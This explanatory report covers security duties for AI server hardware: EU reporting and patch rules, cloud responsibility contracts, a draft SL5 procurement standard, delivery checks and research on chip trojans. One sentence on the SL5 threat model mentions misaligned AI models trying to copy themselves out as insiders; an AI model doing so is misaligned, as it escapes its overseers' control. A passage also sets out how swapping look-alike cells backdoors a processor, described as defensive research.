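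The manufacturer files each report once, on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report goes to ENISA and to a national incident response team, or CSIRT. If the manufacturer has its main establishment in the EU, this is the team in the country where it makes most of its product security decisions. Otherwise, it depends on where the manufacturer's representative, importer, distributor or users are. The team then passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

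However serious a flaw is, the duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Google's lab demonstration of the EDK II flaw would not trigger it. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the time limit starts when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty, and that a customer complaint or a news story can prompt that assessment.

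The duty covers products sold before the Act, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. But it isn't retroactive, so a server maker that knew before September 11, 2026 that attackers were using AMI's BMC flaw does not have to report it.

Some in the industry doubt that companies can meet the first deadline. *In just 20 days, manufacturers face EU's new vulnerability reporting mandates* (The IT Nerd, 2026) quotes Doc McConnell of the security company Finite State, who says the biggest obstacle is visibility. McConnell argues that many manufacturers lack accurate software inventories and know little about the components that others supply. Finite State sells tools for this problem, but the point is fair, because one AI server contains firmware from many companies. However, the early warning doesn't need a full analysis and only has to indicate that there is a reportable event and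 where the product is available. A company that can't tell within three days whether its servers contain an exploited component also has a security problem that a longer deadline wouldn't solve. Still, lawmakers put the steps in an awkward order, because the duty to keep an inventory of software components starts 15 months after the duty to report.

Another complaint is that one attack can require duplicate reports under the Cyber Resilience Act, NIS2, the EU's data protection law (GDPR) and, for banks and some of their suppliers, the financial-sector law DORA. The Commission has proposed a single entry point for all these reports. Before the reporting duty began, Addleshaw Goddard wrote that the proposal was still in the legislative process and would leave the laws' different thresholds and deadlines unchanged. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, marks the Cyber Resilience Act as changed,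 but the current consolidated text there has the same date as the original publication, so anyone relying on an exact article should check for amendments.

There is little public evidence so far about how well the reporting works. *Eighteen Days to CRA Reporting* (2026), from the unofficial guide cyberresilienceact.eu, reports that the platform opened on time. Three days later, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (Markovic, 2026) described it as live. ENISA's first report on trends and the Commission's assessment of the platform are both due by September 2028.

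### Free patches and the support period

The remaining duties start on December 11, 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not place products with known exploitable vulnerabilities on the EU market. They must fix flaws "without delay", in proportion to the risk, and provide free security updates. A manufacturer and a business customer can agree to waive free updates for a tailor-made product, so an AI company that orders customized servers should check its contract for such a waiver.

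The European Union's text doesn't define "without delay" as a number of days, so it is unclear whether a wait like the one for Lenovo's AMI patch would be too long. The words "in relation to the risks" also leave vendors some room to decide that a minor flaw doesn't need a patch.

The manufacturer must support the product for as long as it expects customers to use it, and for at least five years unless the expected use is shorter. At the time of sale, it must state the month and year when support will end. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years, or until support ends if that is later. Buyers of accelerators can therefore compare end-of-support dates between vendors. A vendor could still argue that a shorter period is enough because customers replace AI chips quickly. A buyer who plans to keep the chips longer should object before signing.

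Manufacturers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reporting flaws. Once they release a fix, they must publish the flaw's severity and enough information for users to identify the affected product. They may delay publication in justified cases so that users can patch first. They must also draw up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the software components in a product, but they don't have to give it to customers.

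The Act requires a server maker to take care in choosing components. If it finds a flaw in one, it must tell the component's maker, fix the flaw in its own product, and share any fix it has written. According to Addleshaw Goddard's account of the guidance, it can skip the report if it can confirm that the component's maker already knows, or if nobody maintains the component any longer. Companies that use neglected parts of EDK II still have someone to tell, because TianoCore continues to publish advisories for the project, though the second exception might tempt them not to report.

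The Act has lighter rules for open-source projects. A steward, the Act's term for an organization that provides sustained support for a project, must have a security policy and must report exploited flaws to the extent that it is involved in development, but it can't be fined. If volunteers fix a flaw slowly, the legal pressure falls on the companies that sell products containing their code.

Only the vendor can sign a GPU's firmware, so whether a server maker can obey the law depends partly on what their contract requires the vendor to do.

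Many manufacturers will be able to assess their own products, so these duties don't amount to an independent review of firmware. Stricter procedures apply to products whose core function falls in a listed category, including hypervisors, boot managers and "microprocessors with security-related functionalities". A hypervisor clearly qualifies. An AI accelerator's category is less obvious, because it has security functions but customers buy it to do calculations. A server does not fall under the stricter procedures just because it contains a listed component.

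The law's largest limitation is that a server placed on the market before December 11, 2027 is exempt from everything except the reporting duties, unless someone substantially modifies it after that date. An ordinary security update usually doesn't count as a substantial modification, and identical spare parts supplied for repairs are also exempt. Many of the AI servers now running in Europe will probably be retired without their owners ever having a right to free patches under this law.

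A manufacturer that breaches the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities can also order a product off the market, which might worry a chip vendor more than a fine.

### The security duties of AI developers

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and models, and mostly does not cover chip vendors. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as those used to select job applicants, to resist attempts to change their behavior or outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with companies that supply its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply.

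It is uncertain whether the second rule can be used to get information from a hardware supplier. The article refers to components "used or integrated in" a high-risk system, but the Act's explanatory text deals mainly with software, data and models. A GPU built into a medical device would be easier to call a component than one of thousands in a rented data center. A provider could cite the article in negotiations, but relying on it would be risky.

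These duties also do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Once the rules apply, a high-risk system that the Cyber Resilience Act also covers and that meets that Act's requirements will count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements.

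Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk", to provide adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure. That infrastructure includes servers and their firmware, whether or not the developer owns them. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Developers that sign its safety and security chapter commit to defining which attackers they intend to withstand, including outsiders and their own staff, and to protecting model weights accordingly. They also commit to reporting serious incidents, within five days for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of weights.

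None of this binds the chip vendor. A developer can be legally responsible for securing infrastructure that it can't inspect or patch, so it has to get the help it needs through contracts.

### When a missing update makes a product defective

A new EU product liability directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they weren't careless. EU countries apply it through their own national laws.

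Under product liability law, a manufacturer can usually defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it sold the product. The new directive removes this defense if the defect is due to a lack of software updates needed to keep the product safe, and supplying them was within the manufacturer's control. The directive doesn't itself oblige anyone to provide updates, but a court deciding whether a product was defective can consider the safety requirements that apply to it, including those on cybersecurity. If the manufacturer released the update, it should not be liable for the owner's failure to install it.

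The directive is of little use to AI companies because only individuals can claim compensation under it. They can claim for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. Stolen model weights and a ruined training run are business losses, so the directive doesn't cover them. But if, for example, corrupted firmware made an AI system in a medical device injure a patient, the patient could have a claim against the device's manufacturer and possibly against the maker of the defective component.

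### The United States and China

The United States has no general equivalent of the Cyber Resilience Act. Federal rules often bind the government agency that uses a product instead of the company that made it. CISA's deadline for the AMI flaw, for example, did not bind AMI or the server makers. Procurement law puts indirect pressure on suppliers. From December 2027, a provision of the 2023 defense authorization act will restrict federal purchases of products containing chips from three named Chinese manufacturers, but it does not address how quickly chipmakers fix flaws.

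California's frontier AI law, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering. They must also report critical safety incidents, but theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. The law sets no patching duty for developers' suppliers. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of export-controlled chips, in order to prevent smuggling. Critics fear that such a feature could become a deliberate backdoor.

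China has stricter reporting rules than the EU. Since September 2021, companies that supply network hardware or software in China have had to report vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about them, even if there is no sign of an attack. The rules also restrict publishing details before a fix is available and sharing unpublished flaws with foreign organizations other than the product's supplier. In December 2021 the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud because the company hadn't promptly told it about a critical flaw in the widely used Log4j software. An Alibaba Cloud engineer had found the flaw and reported it to the project's developers.

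The main objection to China's disclosure rules is that the state learns about flaws before users can protect themselves, and could use the flaws for espionage. *Sleight of Hand* (2023), an Atlantic Council report by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, traces how reported vulnerabilities reach organizations connected to China's intelligence services. The need to protect government networks could justify early warning, but it doesn't explain why the government needs details of every unpatched flaw.

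European authorities may also hear about a flaw before users do. Manufacturers have 24 hours to warn the authorities, but no fixed deadline in hours for informing affected users. However, the EU requires reports only of flaws that at least one attacker already knows about, so a leak would do less damage, though it could still help other attackers while there is no patch. National teams can therefore delay sharing a report in exceptional circumstances, including during an embargo. The European Commission adopted detailed conditions for these delays in December 2025, according to its *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, and ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) identifies them as Delegated Regulation 2026/881. If a manufacturer is too slow to inform its users, the national team can inform them instead.

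### An exploited GPU flaw in a rented server

Suppose an American vendor sells GPUs to a server maker. In November 2026 the server maker sells a server under its own name to a large cloud provider in Germany, which rents the whole machine to an AI developer. In February 2027 an attacker uses a flaw in the GPUs' firmware to copy the developer's model weights, and the provider's engineers find evidence of the theft.

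| Company | What it must report | Its part in the fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPU vendor | The exploited flaw, to a national team and ENISA, if it sells the GPU in the EU | Writes and signs the patch, though the Cyber Resilience Act doesn't yet require one |
| Server maker | The same flaw in its own server, within 24 hours of becoming aware | Tests the patch and passes it on, again without a duty under the Act |
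| Cloud provider | The incident, under NIS2, if it is significant | Installs the patch as part of its general duty to manage risk |
| AI developer | The theft, within five days, if it signed the code of practice and the model has systemic risk | Installs any part of the patch that comes in the GPU driver |

If the GPU vendor delivers GPUs only to factories outside the EU, it may not have placed them on the EU market, and the server maker might be the only company with a duty to report the flaw. If the server had gone on sale in January 2028 instead, the server maker would also have had to fix the flaw without delay and free of charge. The GPU vendor would have had the same duty for GPUs that it placed on the EU market itself.

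Neither the cloud provider nor the developer has to report the flaw under the Cyber Resilience Act, but both may do so voluntarily. If someone other than the manufacturer reports an exploited flaw, the national team must inform the manufacturer without undue delay. A tenant can report a flaw to the national team when a vendor ignores its emails.

Recovering the loss is harder. The developer can't use the product liability directive, and any fine under the Cyber Resilience Act goes to the state. The developer normally contracts only with the cloud provider, which contracts with the server maker, which contracts with the GPU vendor. Each contract may cap or exclude liability, so the company that wrote the faulty code could pay little or nothing. A negligence claim under national law might be possible, but the developer would have to prove fault in firmware that it can't read.

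The developer may also be the last to hear about the flaw. The Act requires manufacturers to inform "impacted users" but doesn't define the term. If the patch comes in the driver, the developer runs the affected software itself and has a good argument that it is a user. If the patch is in the firmware package for the GPU tray, the cloud provider is the obvious user, and the vendor may not know that the developer exists. NIS2 requires providers to tell customers about some significant incidents and threats, but it doesn't entitle a tenant to know which firmware its rented server is running or whether the provider has installed the patch.

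## Dividing security duties by contract

A contract can give a tenant the right to know which firmware its rented servers run and set a deadline for the provider to patch them, neither of which NIS2 does. WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026), a law firm's guide for companies building US data centers, recommends allocating security obligations by contract and finding out who owns each vendor and in which countries vendors write and update the firmware of critical systems. A buyer has to know which companies are involved before it can assign duties to them.

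### Who does what in a rented and an owned cluster

Cloud providers publish "shared responsibility" pages that divide the work between provider and customer. The page from CoreWeave, which specializes in renting out GPUs, is fairly clear. CoreWeave runs the hardware, maintains the operating system image and the GPU and network drivers, and handles repairs, replacements and returns to vendors. Customers manage their own programs and data, and have to save their work often enough to recover from losing a server. The page doesn't list firmware separately, but it presumably counts as part of the server hardware, which CoreWeave manages.

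Driver patches complicate that division. The customer picks a major driver version for each group of servers and can let CoreWeave prepare updates automatically. New servers then start with the updated driver, but servers already running keep the old one until someone queues a reboot. A long training run could therefore continue on a vulnerable driver for weeks after a patch was ready, without either company breaching the contract.

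The published wording can also change. In an earlier version of the page, CoreWeave promised to move customers off end-of-life driver versions. Under the December 3 version, customers are told to ask support when the upgrade will happen and who will perform it. A customer who relied on the earlier promise should get it written into the contract.

Other arrangements divide these duties differently. In NVIDIA's *Shared Responsibility Model*, written for its cloud partners, the operator controls everything from the host operating system down, and the tenant manages its applications. Crusoe's *Shared Responsibility Model* lets customers of that GPU cloud change the driver version, but a customer who significantly modifies the supplied setup becomes responsible for it. Under CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model*, customers who rent virtual servers maintain the guest operating system, which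 would normally include its GPU driver. Cisco, which sells security products, warns in its *Navigating Neocloud Solution Brief* that customers who rent whole machines from GPU clouds take on far more security work. The warning is useful, but CoreWeave maintains the drivers on such machines itself, so buyers have to read the particular terms.

The table uses CoreWeave's managed cluster service as the rented example. The last column has terms that a buyer could add.

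| Duty | Rented cluster | Owned cluster | Term to add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching advisories | Provider, for hardware and drivers; AI developer, for its own software | Owner, for every component | Which company reads which vendor's advisories, and how often |
| Supplying the fix | Chip vendor and server maker; provider publishes the driver | Chip vendor and server maker | Maximum days between the chip vendor's release and the server maker's |
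| Testing | Provider tests the servers; AI developer tests its workload | Server maker tests its firmware; owner tests its workload | Early access to the update on a few machines |
| Installing | Provider, for firmware; AI developer helps decide when running servers get a new driver | Owner | Deadline for serious flaws, and who can order a reboot |
| Checking firmware state | Provider | Owner | Tenant's right to firmware versions and attestation for each server |
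| Telling customers | Provider | Chip vendor and server maker tell the owner, who tells its own customers | Notice within a fixed number of days, including for flaws with no fix |
| Replacing unfixable parts | Provider replaces faulty hardware; security flaws not mentioned | Owner, using any warranty or support contract | A serious flaw with no fix counts as a hardware fault |

The rows about information are the weakest for a tenant. On its security page, CoreWeave says it patches "common CVEs" and tells clients about the fixes, but it gives no deadline. CoreWeave's *The bar CISOs should set for AI infrastructure* encourages buyers to ask for a SOC 2 report (an outside auditor's assessment of a company's controls) and for written responsibility terms before confidentiality talks begin. Both are worth having, but a tenant couldn't use either to check whether the BMC in its server has last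 month's patch.

An owner can face a similar gap. For an appliance on the customer's premises, Google Cloud's *Shared responsibility model* makes Google responsible for fixing vulnerabilities "in a timely manner" and publishing firmware updates for download, while the customer installs them. The owner controls when updates are installed but still needs the contract to state a number of days instead of "timely".

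### Procurement terms in the draft SL5 standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft published in March, contains more demanding terms. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a label from a 2024 RAND report on protecting model weights. It means security that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable state hackers.

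The main case for SL5 is an AI lab close to fully automating its own research. The draft's threat model is an operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on the attack with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. They may recruit insiders, break into buildings or compromise a supplier. The threat model also includes misaligned AI models that try to copy themselves out, as a kind of insider, but the draft has no controls specifically for them yet.

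Few buyers face such an enemy, and the standard is voluntary and only at version 0.1. Its supplier controls are still useful to ordinary buyers because most of them come from the US standards agency NIST. The draft adds guidance to NIST's general catalog of security controls, SP 800-53, and relies on a second NIST publication, SP 800-161, for supply chains. In these controls, "developer" means the company that makes the product, such as NVIDIA or Dell, not the AI developer.

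Control SA-4 requires the purchase contract to state the security requirements, the conditions for accepting delivery, and who is responsible for information security and supply-chain risk. NIST's commentary adds that the buyer can set "notification and timing requirements for support, maintenance and updates". Those requirements cover most of what an AI developer needs from its cloud provider, but the developer has to specify the deadlines.

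SA-11 obliges the supplier to keep testing the product after the design stage, produce evidence of the tests, run a "verifiable flaw remediation process", and correct the flaws that testing reveals. It sets no deadline and doesn't explain what makes the process verifiable. Thiergart and colleagues' additions to SA-11 cover counterfeits, the origin of components, settings and physical inspection, but neither of these points. A buyer could ask for a record of when each serious flaw was reported to the supplier, when the supplier confirmed it, and when the fix shipped. The contract should also cover flaws reported by outsiders, because SA-11 mentions only those found in testing and evaluation.

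SR-3(3) requires a main contractor to pass the same controls on to its subcontractors. Without that requirement, a server maker that has promised a cloud provider a patch for the AMI flaw within 30 days may miss the deadline through no fault of its own, because AMI has promised it nothing. The SL5 draft calls for buyers to look as far as "fourth- and fifth-party suppliers". A buyer can rarely see those suppliers' contracts, so it could ask the server maker to confirm in writing that its suppliers have accepted matching deadlines.

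The buyer also needs to know who the suppliers are. NIST's SR-13 calls for an inventory of direct suppliers that pose a cybersecurity risk, including how important each one is. For a DGX B200 bought from NVIDIA, that inventory could list only NVIDIA, although eight other companies make parts with updatable firmware. The SL5 guidance calls for an inventory of all suppliers. Under SR-6, the buyer then reviews the suppliers regularly, including how well they check their own suppliers.

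SR-3(1) calls for several sources of important components. Using several vendors limits the damage from a flaw in one vendor's product, but gives the buyer more firmware to track and more advisories to read. This is realistic for drives and network equipment, and the draft requires two network encryptors from different suppliers, in series, on each link between sites. It is much harder for GPUs, because developers write and tune their software for one vendor's chips. The draft allows for this by calling for other safeguards where the market offers too few suppliers.

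Buyers have to give the chip vendor some security requirements years before the chips are on sale. Contracts under the SL5 draft specify a root of trust inside the accelerator, encrypted links between accelerators, attestation, protection against tampering, and memory that the accelerator can block the host processor from accessing. These features are part of the silicon, so the vendor has to include them before *tapeout*, when the design is final and goes to manufacturing. After that, a buyer who asks for them can at best get them in the next generation of chips. The buyer can still ask for a sample of chips to test before accepting the delivery.

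### A driver flaw in servers without a support license

In 2026 someone who looks after GPU servers for a financial company posted on NVIDIA's public developer forum under the title *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*. NVIDIA had published fixes in May for the flaw, which was in its Linux driver and had a CVSS score of 8.8. The servers were Dell machines on an isolated network. Dell's support staff had told the poster to contact NVIDIA, but the poster had no NVIDIA support license.

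The poster listed what appear to be 11 servers with 55 GPUs, and asked whether patching was necessary at all on an isolated network, what the first safe version of each driver was, and whether one server, running driver 575.57.08, was affected.

Dell's answer fits how the companies divide software support. NVIDIA states in its support guide that customers have no right to support beyond the hardware warranty unless they have bought it. Dell's *NVIDIA Driver Error* tells staff to send customers to NVIDIA for problems with its GPU-sharing software, and notes that NVIDIA usually prefers direct contact if Dell didn't issue the license. Cisco likewise has buyers of its AI servers open software cases with NVIDIA. This arrangement is reasonable for customers who have a license, but no company is obliged to answer those who don't.

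Most of the answers were public. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24187* (2026), the CVE record that NVIDIA wrote for the flaw, lists 595.71.05, 580.159.03 and 535.309.01 as the first safe versions of three driver branches. By that record, three of the servers were already safe and seven needed an update. The flaw is local, so an attacker needs an account or a running program on the machine. Isolation makes that harder for outsiders but doesn't stop an employee or a malicious file that someone carries in.

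The remaining server, the one the writer singled out, has a driver from the R575 branch. The record doesn't list that branch, and its default status is "unaffected", so a scanner might pass the server as safe. The server was probably vulnerable, since the older R535 and newer R580 branches both had the flaw. The sensible step was to move to a fixed R580 driver.

That server contained four H100 NVL cards. According to NVIDIA's licensing guide, each card comes with a five-year AI Enterprise software subscription that includes support and that the owner has to activate. The company may therefore have already paid for the right to ask NVIDIA about the only server that the record left in doubt.

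NVIDIA's *Pricing* lists a subscription at $4,500 per year for each GPU that doesn't come with one. Covering all 55 GPUs at that price would cost $247,500 a year. The subscription includes software and support, but at the standard support level NVIDIA commits only to a first response, within four business hours for urgent cases, and not to a date for a fix.

A term like this in the purchase contract would have settled the matter:

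> Within five working days of a security advisory on any component of these servers, including the GPU and its driver, the seller will tell the buyer in writing which installed versions are vulnerable and which version fixes the flaw. If necessary, the seller will get this information from the component's maker, whether or not the buyer has a support contract with that maker. The seller will provide the update in a form that the buyer can install offline.

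Dell already does similar work. Dell's *DSA-2025-241* (2025) tells owners of its PCs about seven NVIDIA driver flaws and lists affected and corrected versions. The seven include CVE-2025-23276, whose CVE record doesn't give a first safe version. For some of its GPU servers, Dell's *Kernel Panic With NVIDIA A100 MIG Enabled on Certain 570.x Drivers* names the NVIDIA driver version that fixes a crash. The contract term would extend this service to security flaws on servers.

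The financial company's contract with whoever maintains the servers also needs to specify who watches for advisories. Smaller organizations can share that job. OSG, a research-computing consortium, read the same NVIDIA bulletin for its members and told them the Linux driver flaws looked most relevant (OSG, 2026).

### How long the updates last

NVIDIA's longest public promise of security updates is for old gaming cards. *Mafia*, NVIDIA's announcement of a driver for a video game, said that GeForce cards from the Maxwell, Pascal and Volta generations would get their last full driver in October 2025, then quarterly security updates until October 2028. NVIDIA puts the total support at up to 11 years.

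NVIDIA has kept the promise so far. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-24190* (2026), a May 2026 fix included a Windows driver for these three generations. TweakTown's *NVIDIA releases new security driver for GTX 750 through GTX 10-series GPUs* (2026) reported another security-only driver in October. TechSpot had expected only one extra year of critical fixes.

The promise doesn't cover data-center GPUs, for which NVIDIA sets end dates by driver branch. NVIDIA's *Driver Lifecycle* gives an ordinary production branch one year of fixes. A long-term branch gets three years, with critical security updates on a "reasonable effort" basis. The R580 branch ends in June 2028, according to NVIDIA's *Supported Drivers and CUDA Toolkit Versions*. It is the last branch to support the three old generations, so a V100, the Volta data-center card from 2017, should also get about 11 years of driver support.

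That is longer than many AI companies are likely to keep a GPU, although good figures on service life are scarce. The financial company was still using A100s in 2026, six years after NVIDIA introduced them. Three of its A100 servers ran the R535 driver branch, for which support ended in June 2026. NVIDIA still supports the cards, but to keep getting patches, the owner has to move to a newer branch and retest its software. That could take a while on an isolated network, where every update needs manual transfer and approval.

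The rest of the server may lose support before the GPU does. NVIDIA's *References and Guidelines* states that NVIDIA typically services its own systems for five years after it stops selling them, and does not renew service contracts after that. A machine bought two years before sales end would therefore get seven years of service, and one bought on the last day would get five. Another server maker may have different dates for its BMC and start-up firmware. The buyer should ask for the end-of-support date of every part with firmware, and plan to retire the server by the earliest date.

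Some buyers might ask for the firmware's source code in case the supplier stops supporting it. The SL5 draft recommends keeping the source code, build scripts and tests for a buyer's custom-developed components. For a GPU, these would not be enough without the vendor's signing key, which no vendor is likely to hand over. A contract for a longer support period is more realistic.

### Who should carry the burden

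One argument for making suppliers responsible is that only they can repair the code. A single fix from NVIDIA serves every owner of the product. Without it, thousands of owners would each have to work out their own mitigation. Suppliers also decide how much to spend on testing before a sale, and they have less reason to spend more if customers bear all the losses from flaws.

The case for making AI developers responsible is that they choose how the hardware is used and know what is at stake. A chip vendor can't tell whether a GPU will be used to edit holiday photos or to run a model that a foreign state would spend $1 billion to steal. If vendors had to secure every chip against such a state, people editing photos would pay for protection they don't need. The developer is also best placed to judge whether to interrupt a training run for a patch, or to keep its most valuable model off a machine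 whose security is in doubt.

Each argument is right about some of the duties. The supplier should write the fix, and the developer should decide how much risk to accept and pay for unusual protection. Responsibility is harder to assign for information and for chips that no patch can repair.

The supplier should be responsible for telling customers which versions are vulnerable. It has this information, and publishing a complete record takes little work compared with having every customer investigate. The supplier can fairly charge for an engineer to study one customer's network, but a customer shouldn't need a subscription to find out whether its driver is safe.

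Responsibility is harder to assign when a chip has a flaw that can't be fixed. The supplier sold the faulty part, but if it had to replace every chip with a silicon flaw, it would have a strong reason not to look for such flaws or disclose them. A reasonable compromise is for the supplier to replace the chip or refund part of the price when the flaw breaks a security feature the supplier advertised. The developer would bear the cost of other unfixable flaws and should budget for it.

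### How much leverage buyers have

A buyer can get these terms only if the supplier wants the sale enough to accept them. Few companies sell AI accelerators, and even large cloud providers depend on them. *CoreWeave AI Cloud* (Townsend, 2026), a consultant's assessment, describes CoreWeave's computing and network hardware as "ceded to NVIDIA" and lists a $2 billion investment by NVIDIA in January 2026. An AI developer that rents from CoreWeave therefore relies on CoreWeave to negotiate firmware terms with NVIDIA, which is both CoreWeave's main supplier and an investor in it. The investment could give CoreWeave better access to NVIDIA's engineers, but it can't make it easier for CoreWeave to threaten to buy elsewhere.

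Buyers have had more success when acting together. Microsoft and Google got device makers to accept shared firmware reviews through S.A.F.E. Microsoft has also joined Oracle and the chip maker Marvell in a group on common hardware security standards (Design And Reuse, *Marvell, Microsoft and Oracle Establish OCP Working Group*). Vendors have a reason to agree because meeting one common requirement costs less than meeting a different one for each customer. Google also has leverage because it has its own TPUs, but few companies can afford to design chips.

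Frontier developers have published little about what they demand from suppliers, and most of it concerns security features. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that leading labs, including OpenAI, have independently identified confidential computing as essential for protecting their most capable models. The SL5 draft's acknowledgments name Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief, and former security heads of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud, but the draft notes that being listed doesn't imply endorsement. None of this is a public demand that suppliers make repairs within a set number of days. Confidential contracts may contain such demands, but outsiders can't check them.

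Judging by the chips on sale, even these buyers don't get everything they ask for. Thiergart and colleagues found that memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs still depends on protections in the host processor, and that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. As one alternative, they suggest running only GPU programs that the developer has checked, individually and in combination, for ways to leak data. This would be more work for the developer but wouldn't require the vendor's agreement.

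A small buyer has the most leverage before it signs, and should use it to ask for terms the supplier can easily meet, such as prompt notice, exact version numbers and a firm end-of-support date. A cloud tenant can also ask to stop paying for a server that still has a serious flaw after an agreed date. The cloud provider may refuse to promise a patch that another company writes, but it can decide whether to charge for an unpatched server.

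## Checking hardware on delivery and firmware at every start

A supplier can promise genuine parts and sound firmware in a contract, but the buyer still has to check what arrives. It also has to keep checking the firmware, because someone could alter it at any time after delivery. Delivery checks rely on records, inspection and sampling. Later checks are mostly automatic and happen each time the server starts.

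### Before accepting a delivery

The buyer should ask the server maker for a list of each server's serial number, parts, firmware versions and seal numbers. The maker should send this list separately from the shipment, because anyone who swaps a part in transit could also swap a list packed in the crate. Provenance records show where each part came from and who handled it on the way. Some server makers sign the parts list at the factory. Dell, for example, sells Secured Component Verification, which lets the buyer's software compare the parts in the machine with a signed certificate.

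For a DGX B200, the list should cover every part with updatable firmware, including the power supplies. The buyer can later search a software bill of materials to find which machines contain a flawed library, but it can't show whether anyone changed a machine during delivery.

In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for buyers to physically inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods such as X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests. NIST's commentary on this control lists signs that a closer look is necessary, such as a change in packaging, factory or seller. Most buyers can at least photograph the boards and compare them with a unit they trust. This may reveal an extra or relabeled chip, but not altered firmware, because the chip that stores it looks the same.

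The SL5 draft therefore adds three tests on a sample of accelerators before the buyer accepts them. It states only the aim of each test, so the middle column here gives one way to run each.

| Aim | Possible test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Memory isolation holds | Put known data in the GPU's protected memory, then try to read it as the host's administrator | Whether isolation also holds with a different host processor or different settings |
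| Attestation verifies | Request a signed report and check it against the vendor's certificates and reference values | Whether the genuine firmware has flaws |
| Unsigned firmware is refused | On a spare machine, try to install an update with one byte changed | Whether a more careful forgery would get through, as it could on some Supermicro BMCs |

The draft doesn't give a sample size, and a small sample can easily miss bad hardware. Suppose 10 GPUs in a delivery of 1,000 are bad. A buyer who tests 50 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all 10, and would have to test about 260 to reduce that chance to 5%. Attestation is automatic and quick, so the buyer should run it on every GPU and use sampling only for slower tests.

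### What inspection can find inside a chip

A hardware trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuits. Chip vendors such as NVIDIA and AMD send their designs to outside factories, so an attacker could make the change at the factory or in the design files in transit. No patch can remove a hardware trojan. Thiergart and colleagues warn that a backdoor added during manufacturing could bypass every other security mechanism.

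Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes a 2023 experiment that provides the best evidence on finding such changes. The researchers couldn't alter finished chips, so they made 40 small changes to the design files for four kinds of chip and then looked for mismatches between the chips and the files. They removed material from the chips to expose the lowest layers, took thousands of images with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each standard cell (a small ready-made logic circuit) with the design. The software found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. All three changes it missed were on the chip with the smallest features, 28 nanometers.

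The team hoped that sharper images and better software would find the rest. In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same images with an improved method that missed none of the original changes. But they also found that some cells with opposite functions look the same from the back of the chip. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer leaves it unchanged. The 28-nanometer library had five such pairs that their method couldn't tell apart.

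They then used these look-alikes to design a backdoor for Ibex, a small open-source processor. Swapping two cells in the 28-nanometer version, or three in a 65-nanometer version, made the processor treat every program as if it had the highest privileges. They tested this only in design files and simulations, without manufacturing the chip. Their simple backdoor would be easy to notice once a program did something it shouldn't be able to do. A backdoor that waits for a secret trigger would be harder to notice but would require changing many more cells.

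More expensive imaging, which shows the chemical treatment of the silicon, might distinguish some of the pairs. A cheaper remedy, which only the chip vendor can apply, is to design the chip without cells that have look-alikes. Dorschel and colleagues expect this to have little effect on the chip's size or speed.

An AI developer would find this inspection much harder than these researchers did, because it doesn't have the GPU's design files and a modern GPU has tens of billions of transistors, with features far smaller than 28 nanometers. At the 2023 experiment's false-alarm rate, a chip with a billion cells would produce roughly 330,000 false alarms. The inspection also destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a factory could put a trojan in only part of a batch, so taking a few chips apart wouldn't show that the others are safe.

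Chip designers can try to leave less room in a layout for an attacker to insert malicious circuitry. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with 23 designers in total tried to harden 7-nanometer layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts had some exploitable weaknesses.

Comparing a chip with its design also can't reveal a mistake in the design itself. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) examined part of NVDLA, an AI accelerator design that NVIDIA has made public. In simulation, the module accepted all 31 test requests without checking whether the sender had permission, and 30 of them visibly reached other parts of the accelerator. A module built exactly to this design would lack the same check, though this may be harmless if the surrounding chip blocks untrusted senders first.

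Nobody has publicly documented a factory-made trojan in an AI accelerator, and firmware flaws are far easier for most attackers to exploit. Buyers should probably leave chip imaging to vendors and governments, and limit what a compromised chip could do. The SL5 draft, for example, calls for hardware that caps how much data can leave the area holding the model weights. If the cap is low enough, copying the weights would take too long to be practical, even if every GPU inside had a backdoor.

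### Secure boot and attestation, step by step

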